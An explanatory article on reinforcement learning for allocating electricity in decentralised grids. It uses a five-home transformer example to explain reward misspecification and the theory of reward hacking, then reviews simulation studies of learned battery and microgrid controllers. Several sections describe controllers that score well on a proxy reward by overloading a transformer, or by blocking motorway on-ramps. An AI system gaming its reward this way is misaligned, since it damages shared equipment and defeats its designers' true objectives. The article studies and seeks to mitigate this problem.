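# Reinforcement learning for allocating electricity in decentralised grids, and the risks of a misspecified reward

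## The allocation problem and how reinforcement learning is applied to it

*A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (Salaorni, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) describes older electricity grids, in which a few large producers supplied everyone and customers only had to sign a supply contract. In a decentralised grid, customers also own solar panels, batteries, electric cars and heat pumps. These are distributed energy resources, small devices at or near the customer that produce electricity, store it or can shift when they use it. There must be some way to decide when each device runs. Many researchers now try to do this with reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it.

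Designers and users want cheap electricity, warm houses, batteries that last and equipment that stays within its ratings. Together these form the true objective, even if nobody has written it down. The program maximises a proxy reward, which is a number that approximates the true objective. The proxy reward is misspecified if it ranks some ways of running the devices differently from the true objective. A program can then score well while it overloads equipment, wears out batteries or raises prices.

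### Decisions, limits and actors

Operating a decentralised grid means deciding, for every device and every interval of the day, whether to produce, store, consume or trade electricity, and how much. Timing matters because a growing share of supply depends on the weather. Wind and solar generated 30% of Belgium's electricity in 2024, up from 13% in 2015, according to Ruddick's (2026) Brussels doctoral thesis, *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems*. Belgian wholesale prices that year were typically lowest around 04:00 and 13:00 and highest around 08:00 and 19:00. A battery that charges at 04:00 and discharges at 19:00 shifts energy from when it is plentiful to when it is scarce, and its owner keeps the difference in price.

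Physical limits constrain all of these decisions. Across the whole grid, supply must equal demand at every moment, or the frequency of the alternating current drifts. Locally, the voltage must stay within a band around its nominal value, and each line and transformer overheats above a certain load. The limits on voltage, line current and transformer load are called the network limits. A battery also has a maximum power at which it can charge or discharge, and its state of charge (the filled share of its capacity) cannot go above full or below empty.

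Some limits are stricter than others. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists power balance, equipment ratings and storage capacity among those that must hold at every moment, but says some line and voltage limits can be briefly exceeded. It treats a driver's wish for a fully charged car by morning as a target to approach as closely as possible.

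Four parties are involved. The household owns the devices, pays the bill and notices when the house is cold. An aggregator is a company that controls many distributed energy resources together and sells their combined flexibility; the fleet it controls is called a virtual power plant. The distribution network operator runs the local lines and transformers and is responsible for keeping the network within its limits. The market operator runs the auctions that set the hourly price by matching offers to sell with offers to buy.

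The wholesale price reaches the aggregator and, on some tariffs, the household. Neither usually receives a signal about the load on the local transformer, since the wholesale price is the same on both sides of it. Belgium partly addresses this with a capacity tariff, which penalises high peak demand for every consumer with a digital meter, but a household's peak may not fall in the same hour as the transformer's.

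Researchers usually apply reinforcement learning to the economic decisions in running a grid. Salaorni and colleagues describe a common scheme with three layers of control for a microgrid, a local grid that can run connected to the main network or cut off from it. The first layer keeps power stable from instant to instant, the second corrects deviations in voltage and frequency, and the third controls battery use and the amount of electricity traded with the main grid. They use classical automation for the first two layers and a learned controller for the third.

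### Five homes behind one transformer

In the example used throughout, five homes share a transformer rated at 20 kW. Each home has a battery that can charge at up to 5 kW and has room for 5 kWh. The homes' other loads draw 10 kW in total. Electricity is cheap for one hour, and energy stored in that hour replaces energy the homes would otherwise buy in the evening. Each stored kilowatt-hour therefore saves the difference between the two prices, called the spread, which is 20p per kWh on an ordinary day. The example ignores battery losses.

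If all five batteries charge at full power, the load on the transformer is 10 + (5 × 5) = 35 kW, which is 15 kW over its rating. The transformer can supply only 20 − 10 = 10 kW for charging, enough for two batteries at full power or all five at 2 kW. Over the hour, charging all five at full power would store 25 kWh and save £5.00, while charging within the rating stores 10 kWh and saves £2.00. No single battery causes the overload, since one battery charging alone at full power would bring the load to only 15 kW.

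### Solving the problem without learning

Most energy devices run on fixed rules. In the usual defaults Ruddick gives, a home battery charges when the solar panels produce more than the home needs and discharges when they produce less, and a car charger runs at maximum power until the car is full. Such rules are easy to write and check, but they don't account for anything their author left out. For example, "Charge at full power in the cheapest hour" is a sensible rule for one home, but in the five-home example it puts 35 kW on the transformer.

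Mathematical optimisation starts by describing the problem as a set of quantities to choose, a formula for the cost, and the constraints that any answer must satisfy. Ruddick gives the example of a car that needs 2 kWh between 20:00 and midnight, with a charger limited to 1 kW. Electricity costs €0.10 per kWh until 22:00 and €0.05 afterwards. Under the default rule, the car charges immediately, which costs €0.20. The optimal solution is to charge 1 kWh in each of the last two hours, which costs €0.10.

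For the five homes, let a₁ to a₅ be the charging power of each battery in kW. The problem is to maximise 20 × (a₁ + … + a₅), with each a between 0 and 5, subject to 10 + a₁ + … + a₅ ≤ 20. In every optimal solution, the charging adds up to exactly 10 kW. The transformer's rating is a constraint, so nobody has to choose a penalty for exceeding it. But somebody has to specify the 10 kW of other load in advance, and in a real street that figure is a forecast.

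Model predictive control handles forecast errors by replanning often. The controller uses a model of the system and forecasts of prices, weather and demand to plan, for example, the next 24 hours. It carries out only the first hour of the plan, then takes new measurements and plans the next 24 hours again. Ruddick's review includes a microgrid simulation by Palma-Behnke and colleagues in which replanning every hour brought economic benefits over planning once a day. The method finds the best possible schedule if the model and forecasts are perfect and the plan covers the whole period. Real models are imperfect. One written entirely from physical equations takes engineers a long time to produce for a complicated building, and one fitted to data can fail badly in conditions the data do not cover.

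Sources differ on how widely these methods are used. Ruddick calls model predictive control a proven technology and points to its use by large industrial firms such as ABB and in popular home-automation software. *EcoNet* (2025), a paper on planning household energy use, reports that neither model predictive control nor reinforcement learning has been widely adopted for managing distributed energy resources. Both claims can be true if the first is about whether working products exist and the second is about the typical household device, which still follows a rule.

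### Why researchers try learning

Reinforcement learning is attractive mainly because the designer need not write down how the system behaves. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), the most common kind requires only a reward and a definition of the states and actions beforehand, with no knowledge of the dynamics. Ruddick points out that a standard predictive controller will keep using its forecasts even if they are consistently poor, whereas a learning controller can adjust to the particular house it runs in. Su and colleagues add that some parts of the problem, such as how other parties bid in an electricity market, have no explicit model to begin with. They also note that optimising a large network takes heavy computation for every decision, while a neural network does its heavy computation during training and then produces actions quickly.

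Reinforcement learning has considerable drawbacks. Training requires a lot of experience, and the resulting neural network is hard to interpret. Schoellig and colleagues note that the method does not by itself guarantee that the system will stay within limits. A controller learning by trial and error on a live grid would make its errors there, so power grid researchers mostly train controllers in simulators. This removes part of the method's advantage, because many simulators are themselves models that somebody had to build, and Su and colleagues warn that inaccuracies in them can lead to unsafe actions.

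A learned controller can also look better than it is when compared with a poor set of rules. In a simulation described in Climate Change AI's *Using Reinforcement Learning to Improve Energy Management for Grid-Interactive Buildings*, two learning methods outperformed a default set of if-then rules but not a carefully tuned set.

### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical form of the problem is the Markov decision process. At each time step t, the controller receives a state sₜ, the readings that describe the situation, such as the hour, the price, the load and each battery's state of charge. It returns an action aₜ, such as a charging power. The transition rule, which is usually probabilistic, determines the next state from the current state and action. The reward R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the score for that step. A policy π is the learned rule that maps the controller's observations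 to its actions.

A policy that does well now may do badly later, so the quantity to maximise adds up the rewards over time, with later ones counting for less. Su and colleagues write this expected discounted reward as

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ] = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

where E stands for the average over everything uncertain (weather, prices, people's habits) when the controller follows π, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1.

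According to the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor γ keeps the sum of rewards finite when operation has no end date and gives near rewards more weight than distant ones. At γ = 0, the controller maximises only its immediate reward.

The choice of discount factor γ can determine whether a battery charges at all. Suppose that electricity costs 10p per kWh at 04:00 and 30p at 19:00, fifteen hourly steps later, and that the reward records each payment or saving when it happens. With γ = 0.99, the evening saving counts for 0.99¹⁵ × 30p, or about 26p, well above the 10p cost of charging. With γ = 0.9, it counts for only about 6p, so the best policy under that reward leaves the battery empty, even though every price in the reward is correct. The five-home example avoids this problem by crediting the whole 20p price difference when the battery charges.

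"Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything from the past that affects what happens next. Salaorni and colleagues give their battery controller the state of charge, the battery's temperature, estimates of demand and solar generation, the buying and selling prices, and the time of day and of year. They encode the two times as positions on a circle, so that 23:59 is next to 00:00. Current demand is not known when the controller must act, so they use the value from the previous step.

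Often the readings do not capture the full state, which makes the problem partially observable. For example, a controller that reads only its own home's meter has no data on the shared transformer's load, even though that load influences the effect of its actions.

### How a controller learns a policy

Value-based methods learn how good each action is and then pick the best. They estimate Q(s, a), the discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. The usual way to improve the estimate is temporal-difference learning, which compares the old estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Suppose a controller's estimate for storing one kilowatt-hour at 04:00 is zero. It charges, pays 10p, and reaches a state with an estimated value of 25p. With γ = 0.99, the new target is −10 + 0.99 × 25 = 14.75p. The algorithm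 moves the old estimate a fraction of the way there, say a tenth, to about 1.5p, and over many repetitions the estimates settle. A small problem can keep its estimates in a table. Deep Q-networks replace the table with a neural network but keep the temporal-difference target, as the textbook chapter *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Picking the best action means comparing all of them, which becomes harder as the number of devices grows. If each of the five batteries can charge at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 kW, there are 7,776 joint actions.

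Actor-critic methods use two functions, usually both neural networks. The actor is the policy, which takes the state and outputs an action, and this can be any charging power on a continuous scale. The critic estimates the value of the actor's choices. After each step, the algorithm computes the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the value the critic predicted and the value implied by the reward and the next state. It uses this error to adjust the actor, making an action more likely if it turned out better than predicted and less likely if it turned out worse. The review *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes this loop. Proximal policy optimisation and soft actor-critic are two widely used actor-critic algorithms. In either family, the reward is the only measure of success in the calculation, so a consequence the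 designer left out of it affects what the controller learns only if it changes some other term.

### The five homes as a learning problem

Suppose that an aggregator controls all five batteries with one policy. The state is the hour, the spread d, the other load L, and the energy already stored in each battery. The action is the list of charging powers a₁ to a₅, each between 0 and 5 kW. In the transition, each battery gains the energy that it charged during the hour, while the spread and the other load change with the market and with what people do at home. Because the step lasts one hour, a kilowatt of charging is a kilowatt-hour stored, and the reward in pence is

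R = d × (a₁ + … + a₅) − w × max(0, L + a₁ + … + a₅ − 20)

The first term is the saving. The second is the overload penalty, which is zero up to 20 kW and w pence for each kilowatt-hour above that level. On an ordinary day, with d = 20 and L = 10, the reward is as follows.

| Action in the cheap hour | Transformer load | Saving | Overload | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No battery charges | 10 kW | 0p | 0 kWh | 0 |
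| Two batteries charge at 5 kW | 20 kW | 200p | 0 kWh | 200 |
| All five charge at 2 kW | 20 kW | 200p | 0 kWh | 200 |
| All five charge at 5 kW | 35 kW | 500p | 15 kWh | 500 − 15w |

The second and third actions receive the same reward, even though three households save nothing under one of them. This reward has no term for how the savings are shared or for battery wear.

Salaorni and colleagues include battery wear in their reward, which is the profit or loss from trading minus the cost of degradation. They calculate this cost by dividing the health the battery has just lost by the total health it can lose before replacement, then multiplying by the replacement cost. For a £3,000 battery due for replacement at 80% of its original capacity, losing 0.01 percentage points of capacity costs £1.50. They also subtract a penalty when the controller's command exceeds what the battery can physically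 deliver or absorb. The reward has no term for the load on a transformer shared with neighbours.

A battery's own limits are easy to impose because the device can check them itself. In *GridLearn* (2021), a simulator of buildings on a shared distribution network, each storage device that receives a charging signal first calculates from its state of charge how much energy it can take. Network limits are harder to impose because the load on a transformer depends on every home behind it. Su and colleagues identify the main difficulty in training safe controllers for power systems as moving from keeping actions within bounds to keeping the resulting state of the network within bounds.

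The remaining choice in the five-home reward is w, and designers have little guidance for setting it. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists rewards that several teams wrote for controllers that rearrange the connections of a power grid. One subtracts 50 times the fraction by which each line exceeds its limit, the same shape as the overload term above, and gives −200 if the run ends in failure. Other teams set the score for failure at −300 and at −1, on their own reward scales, and another combined four terms with weights of 30, 200, 20 and 3. According to Su and colleagues, too large a weight makes a controller overly cautious, while too small a weight can leave the transformer unprotected.

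## What theory proves about optimising a proxy reward

### The overload penalty as a price

Suppose the designer of the five-home reward sets the overload weight w at 30p per kilowatt-hour, and one controller runs all five batteries. On an ordinary day, with a spread of 20p, full charging gives a reward of 500 − (15 × 30) = 50p, while charging within the transformer's rating gives 200p. A controller that maximises this reward therefore stays within the limit.

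On a day when the spread is 50p, charging within the rating earns 10 × 50 = 500p, while full charging earns 25 × 50 − 450 = 800p. The controller therefore maximises its reward by charging fully, which runs a 20 kW transformer at 35 kW for an hour. Above 20 kW, each extra kilowatt-hour earns the spread minus a 30p penalty, so this soft penalty does not prevent overloading when the spread exceeds 30p.

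Raising the weight to 60p only moves the threshold to a spread of 60p. A weight above the highest possible spread would be enough if the designer knew that spread and the controller always knew the other load. But the controller usually has only a forecast of the other load. Suppose this load is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 15 kW, and the spread is the ordinary 20p. An extra kilowatt-hour of charging always earns 20p and costs 30p only if the transformer is overloaded, so the best policy adds charge until the chance of overload reaches 20/30. It charges at about 11.7 kW and overloads the transformer on two ordinary days out of three. Reducing that to one day in a hundred would take a weight of £20 per kilowatt-hour. Some training methods adjust the weight automatically, but here it stays fixed.

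### When a pair of rewards is hackable

Whether the overload on the 50p day is a mistake depends on its actual cost. Suppose each kilowatt-hour of overload does 60p of damage to the transformer, twice the penalty in the reward. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the controller has three choices.

| Choice on a 50p day | Overload | Proxy reward (30p penalty) | True reward (60p damage) |
|---|---|---|---|
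| Idle: no charging | 0 kWh | 0p | 0p |
| Limited charging: 10 kW in total | 0 kWh | 500p | 500p |
| Full charging: 25 kW in total | 15 kWh | 800p | 350p |

The proxy ranks full charging above limited charging, and the true reward ranks them the other way round. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), turned this kind of reversal into the first formal definition of the problem. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies Π, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

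J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected discounted rewards under R₁ and R₂. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Two rewards are unhackable on a set of policies Π if at least one is trivial or if the two are equivalent. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy in Π the same value, so it never ranks one policy above another. Two rewards are equivalent if they put the policies in the same order, as a reward in pence and the same reward in pounds do. The main theorem is that no other pairs of rewards are unhackable if Π contains an open set. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and that every state can be reached. An open set is, roughly, a policy together with every policy that results from slightly changing its action probabilities. The set of all stochastic policies, which choose actions with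 some probability, contains one.

This is because a policy's expected reward, J, is a weighted sum. Let F(s, a) be the policy's visit count, the discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. Then J = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a), so for each reward there is one direction in the space of visit counts along which J rises fastest. If two rewards have different directions, some small change in the visit counts raises one and lowers the other. In the five-home example, moving one percentage point of probability from limited to full charging raises the proxy by 3p and lowers the true reward by 1.5p. No such change exists if the directions are the same, in which case the rewards are equivalent.

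Skalse and colleagues show that, in general, the reversals can also occur among policies that a competent algorithm might learn. The theorem applies to the policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy score, and to those that nearly always take one particular action in each state, because both sets contain an open set.

### Finite sets of policies

If the controller can choose only from a finite list of policies, unhackable proxies exist. The original theorem stated that, for any true reward and any finite list containing at least two policies with different visit counts, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition by requiring that the visit counts do not all lie on one straight line. For example, if the list has only two policies and the true reward ranks one above the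 other, a non-trivial proxy must also rank them, so it is either equivalent to the true reward or reverses the ranking and is hackable.

With the three choices in the table, a proxy that gives 1 for any charging and 0 for idling is unhackable, because it scores limited and full charging equally and never reverses a true ranking. It becomes hackable once the controller can randomise. Charging fully 60% of the time and idling otherwise scores 0.6 on this proxy and is truly worth 210p, while limited charging 50% of the time scores only 0.5 but is worth 250p.

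An unhackable proxy can also still lead to a bad outcome. The tied proxy rewards limited and full charging equally, so a controller may choose full charging and damage the transformer. The theorem shows only that some unhackable proxy exists, and the proxy with the 30p penalty is hackable on the same list of three.

Leaving something out of a reward can be harmless, but it's hard to tell by inspection whether it is. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, all equally important to the owner. A reward for cleaning two of the rooms is unhackable, but a reward for cleaning only one is hackable, because it ranks that room above the other two together. For a battery reward with no term for wear, the question is whether wear could ever outweigh a difference in the remaining terms.

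### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

Hackability is defined by comparing pairs of policies, regardless of the order in which training reaches them. In practice, optimising a proxy often increases the true reward at first. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why further optimisation can then reduce it. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

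They explain this geometrically, treating each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. These points fill a shape with flat faces, and policies that never randomise sit at its corners. Training roughly follows the direction in which the proxy rises fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, training that starts inside the shape improves both at first. When the path hits a face, it must turn to follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

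In the 50p example, the shape is a triangle with idle, limited charging and full charging at its corners. Suppose the controller starts by choosing each with probability one third, which gives a proxy reward of 433p and a true reward of 283p. The steepest path reduces idling until it reaches zero. The controller then chooses full charging 62% of the time and limited charging 38% of the time, for a proxy reward of 685p and a true reward of 408p. After that, the proxy can rise only if full charging replaces limited charging, so training ends with the proxy at 800p and the true reward down to 350p.

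Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to derive a rule for stopping early. The designer supplies an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, after removing any part of either that no policy can affect. Training stops before the first step for which

(gain in proxy reward) ÷ (distance moved in visit counts) < sin θ × (length of the proxy reward vector)

If θ is an upper bound, the true reward cannot fall before the stopping point. If each step also yields less proxy reward per unit of distance than the one before, as it does on the steepest path, the stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward of any point on the path.

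In the example, the angle is about 39 degrees and the proxy vector has length 572, so the threshold is 358. The stretch that removes idling gains 572 per unit of distance, which is above the threshold, so training continues. The stretch along the edge gains only 212, so training stops there, with the true reward at 408p. This is 58p better than training to the end, but 92p worse than always charging within the limit. The rule depends heavily on θ. If a designer set the bound at 20 degrees, the threshold would be 195 and training would continue to full charging.

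Karwowski and colleagues also measured how often the drop occurs. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids of squares and random networks of states, and drew pairs of rewards at random. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Their stopping rule, given the correct angle, prevented every drop, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule is cautious because it stops as soon as any true reward within that angle of the proxy could start to fall.

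A rise followed by a fall is only one possible pattern. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists three others for when a language model's outputs are selected by proxy score: steady improvement, immediate decline, and a fall followed by a rise.

### Correlation with the true reward under a reference policy

Almost every practical reward is hackable by Skalse's definition, so it is a poor guide to which rewards are dangerous. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a less strict definition based on a reference policy, such as the rule that currently controls a battery. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, where r > 0, across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward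 than the reference policy.

Their traffic example shows how the correlation breaks down. In human driving, journeys tend to be shorter when average speed is higher, so speed is a reasonable proxy for traffic flow. But a controller that maximises average speed can use its cars to block a motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars behind the blockage wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so it hardly affects the correlation measured on their driving.

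The same thing can happen with the batteries. Suppose that on 50p days the reference policy idles 10% of the time, charges within the limit 89% of the time and charges fully 1% of the time. The proxy and true rewards in the table then have a correlation of 0.96. A controller that maximises the proxy charges fully every time and earns a true reward of 350p, while the reference policy earns 448.5p. This is reward hacking under both definitions, despite the high correlation.

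Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much true reward a policy π gains over the reference policy:

[J(π, R) − J(π_ref, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × { [J(π, R̃) − J(π_ref, R̃)] / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) × χ²) }

R is the true reward and R̃ the proxy. J is now scaled to an average reward per step, and each σ is the standard deviation of a reward under the reference policy. The last term contains χ², the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much π's visits to states and actions differ from the reference policy's. It grows quickly when π often does something that the reference policy rarely does. A policy that always chooses full charging has a χ² of 1/0.01 − 1 = 99, while one that always chooses limited charging has a χ² of 1/0.89 − 1, or about 0.12.

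With these numbers, the bound guarantees a true gain of about 32p for limited charging, which actually gains 51.5p. For full charging, the bound allows a loss of up to about 99.5p, and the actual loss is 98.5p. Maximising the right-hand side of the bound instead of the raw proxy would therefore favour limited charging over full charging. This is regularisation towards the reference policy, in which the controller maximises the proxy minus a penalty for departing from that policy.

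The penalty for departing from the reference policy has to apply to the states the controller reaches as well as to its choice in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a simulated insulin controller. Its individual doses are close to those of the reference policy, but the small differences accumulate until patients' glucose is far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a battery controller that discharges slightly more than usual each hour could reach the evening peak with an empty battery.

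The theorem guarantees an increase in the true reward only when the right-hand side is above zero. Computing that side requires r, which depends on the true reward that nobody has written down. The theorem also covers only policies that stay within what the reference policy sometimes does. If the reference policy never overloads the transformer, the proxy and true rewards in the table agree on everything it does, so r equals 1 but gives no information about overloads. Regularisation helped in the paper's simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, none of which involved a power grid.

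Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tighten the guarantee in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They consider every true reward that would have correlation r with the proxy and choose the policy that does best under the least favourable one. In the battery example, their bound raises the guaranteed gain from limited charging from 32p to about 36p. They still have to choose r, and they report that no principled method exists for choosing it. They tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case result. The least favourable reward can be arbitrarily bad in regions the reference policy never visits, so in principle the method keeps the controller out of them. In practice, a neural network estimates how unusual each action is, and Liu and colleagues found that controllers entered such regions when this network was trained too little.

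Another approach is to correct the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. This rules out hacking in Laidlaw's sense, but the repaired reward may still rank other pairs of policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

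### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer who chose a 30p penalty was probably thinking of ordinary days. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind, such as ordinary days. Their central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce the behaviour they actually want in those situations.

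The method starts with a set of candidate true rewards, each a weighted sum of measurable features such as energy stored and overload. For a candidate with weights w, Bayes' rule gives

P(w | written reward, design situations) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w is a list of weights, and P(w) is the candidate's probability before anyone sees the written reward. φ̃ is the average of the features when a controller follows the written reward in the design situations, so w·φ̃ is how good that behaviour would be if the candidate were the true reward. β is the designer's assumed level of competence. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written, so that a candidate does not become more probable merely because every written reward would score well under it.

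Suppose the true cost of an overload could be 30p, 60p or 100p per kilowatt-hour, all equally likely at first. On the 20p days the designer had in mind, the written reward leads to limited charging, which is the best choice under all three costs. Assuming a competent designer, the written 30p is therefore only weak evidence that the true cost is 30p, and the three candidates remain almost equally likely. On a 50p day, full charging would be worth 800p, 350p or −250p respectively, while limited charging would be worth 500p in every case. A planner that guards against the worst case would therefore limit charging. A planner that uses the average would do the same, because full charging averages 300p.

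Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined the inference with risk-averse planning in a small simulated world, where it steered a robot around lava that the designer had never considered. In practice, the approach requires a record of the situations the reward was designed for. Computing Z(w) exactly also requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written, so they approximated it. Finally, the candidate rewards must be able to express the missing concern. If the controller has no measurement related to transformer load, no choice of weights can penalise overloads.

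### Errors in the simulator

The results so far assume that the controller trains in an accurate environment, but a correct reward in an inaccurate simulator can cause the same kind of reversal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines two models of an environment as exploitable if, under the same reward, policy π has a higher value than π′ in one model and a lower value in the other. It proves the counterpart of Skalse's theorem, that on any policy set containing an open set, two models are exploitable unless they order the policies identically or every policy has the same value in one of them. Restricting the controller to a finite list of policies is less helpful here, because the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy do not guarantee an unexploitable simulator.

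The paper also gives a way to limit the size of the reversals. Let δ be the largest error in the simulator's next-state probabilities, measured as total variation distance (the most by which the simulator can misstate the probability of any set of next states). With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, no two policies can be reversed by more than ε in both models if

1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ × [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ]

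The left-hand side is the effective planning horizon. Suppose δ is 0.001. With a discount factor of 0.9, the horizon is 10 steps, and the formula rules out reversals larger than about 0.09 out of a maximum total reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, and reversals of up to about 9 out of a maximum of 100 remain possible. A shorter horizon is therefore safer, but the battery in the earlier example never charged with a discount factor of 0.9.

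### What the theorems leave open

None of these results measures how often harmful hacking happens in practice. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking, because training may never reach the policies concerned. Their definition also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which an algorithm that maximises the proxy is unlikely to find. They judged in 2022 that reward hacking had so far usually been avoidable with some care. The 19.3% rate that Karwowski and colleagues found is for random rewards in artificial environments. Engineers do not choose grid rewards at random, so the rate for battery controllers could be much lower or higher.

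The size of the loss on a real grid is also unknown. In the five-home example, it depends almost entirely on the assumed 60p of damage. If the true cost were 40p per kilowatt-hour, full charging on a 50p day would be worth £6.50, and overloading the transformer would be right. If it were £5, full charging in the same hour would lose £62.50. The yearly total would also depend on how many days have a spread above 30p and how well the controller can predict the other load.

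The proofs also assume a simpler control problem than the grid's. Skalse's and Karwowski's results require finitely many states and actions, whereas charging power and state of charge vary continuously. All the theorems concern a single controller in an environment with fixed rules. If each of the five homes had its own learning controller, the transformer load that each controller faced would also depend on the other four, whose policies would be changing as they learned.

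## Simulations of how well learned controllers allocate electricity

Researchers use simulations to measure how well a trained controller runs a particular battery or street, because none of the theorems predicts this. They train a controller on past prices, weather and demand, run it on other days, and compare its cost with that of another method on the same days.

A percentage saving means little unless the controller is compared with a good method. No controller can beat a planner that is given every future price and load, so the gap between the two is the most that better control could still save. The main practical alternative to learning is a model predictive controller with realistic forecasts. Results also depend on whether the controller had already trained on the test days and whether the simulation includes lines and transformers. A simulation of the five homes without the transformer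 would rank full charging first and would not show the overload.

### Battery and microgrid dispatch

Salaorni and colleagues tested their battery controller on simulated Italian households with 3 kW of solar panels and a 21 kWh battery. Each hour, the controller chooses a fraction between 0 and 1. If the panels produce more than the home uses, that fraction of the surplus goes into the battery and the rest goes to the grid. If they produce less, the battery covers that fraction of the shortfall. The battery therefore cannot charge from the grid when electricity is cheap, unlike the batteries in the five-home example.

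The controller was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for 100 episodes, using 370 household consumption profiles and four years of Italian prices. It was then tested on 28 other profiles and a later year of prices. Costs, including battery wear, were 6.7% lower than under the best fixed rule and 3.2% lower than under an earlier learned controller.

The best fixed rule was never to use the battery, because wear made heavy use expensive. The other rules used the battery for 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of every surplus or shortfall, regardless of price. A rule that used the battery only when the price covered the wear would have been a harder test, as would a predictive controller. The comparison also lacked a planner with perfect foresight, so it is unclear how much of the possible saving the 6.7% represents. A paired statistical test across the 28 households gave a p-value of 0.0052,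 so the advantage is unlikely to come from a few favourable homes. That test does not measure how much the result would vary if the controller were retrained.

Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used stronger comparisons in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning for the Coordination of Distributed Energy Resources*. Their simulated microgrid has a solar array, a wind turbine, a diesel generator, a battery and a cooling system. A single controller observes the battery's state of charge, solar and wind output, indoor and outdoor temperature, demand, prices and the time. It sets the power of the generator, battery and cooling system. The reward is the negative of the operating cost, excluding battery wear. Grid electricity costs 4p per kWh at night, 30p in the morning and evening peaks and 12p otherwise, while diesel generation costs 20p.

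Deng and colleagues first train a neural network to imitate an optimisation solver, which uses a model of the microgrid to produce good decisions for one month of data. They then use PPO to improve the network for 3,000 episodes in a simplified simulator, with a second month of data. PPO training continues on two more months of data in what they call the actual environment, which is also a simulation but models the battery and the building in more detail. They test the controller on a fifth month of data that was not used in training.

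Averaged over ten training runs, the best version cost £723.88 (6.57%) more than perfect foresight over the 30 test days. It beat a stochastic predictive controller, which plans against ten representative scenarios of demand, weather and renewable output. PPO without the imitation stage had the highest cost of all the methods tested, higher even than a predictive controller that looked only one hour ahead.

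The imitation stage therefore matters a great deal, but the 6.57% figure comes from copying near-optimal decisions, and the solver needed an existing model of the microgrid to find them. Deng and colleagues also tested imitation of worse decisions, which they produced by forcing the solver's cost to be 10%, 20% or 30% above its optimum. The worst set of decisions never used the battery. In the training comparison, controllers that first imitated any of the sets still ended up better than PPO trained from scratch, so an operator's imperfect historical records might be enough to help.

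The comparison with predictive control is less convincing. Deng and colleagues limited the planner to horizons of one to three hours because longer forecasts would give it more information than the learned controller had, and because planning further ahead would take too long. But the tariff follows the same schedule every day, so the learned controller, which receives the time, can learn from months of experience when prices change. A planner with a three-hour horizon has no information at 07:00 about the 16:00 peak.

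Computing time is not much of an obstacle either. The three-hour planner took about 84 minutes (5,030 seconds) for the whole month, and each extra hour of horizon added about 11 minutes. At that rate, a 24-hour horizon would take under six hours per month of operation, although computing time could grow faster than that. With ordinary forecasts, such a planner might come out above or below the learned controller's 6.57%.

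### Buildings, car charging and voltage

Heating and cooling can also store energy, since a building holds its temperature for a while. Deng's controller learned to cool the space before each of the two daily price peaks, keeping the average temperature within the comfort band, and then used less power during the peak. When many buildings are coordinated, they may all pre-cool at once. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) lists CityLearn as a benchmark for this kind of work, covering urban energy management and demand response (shifting when customers use electricity).

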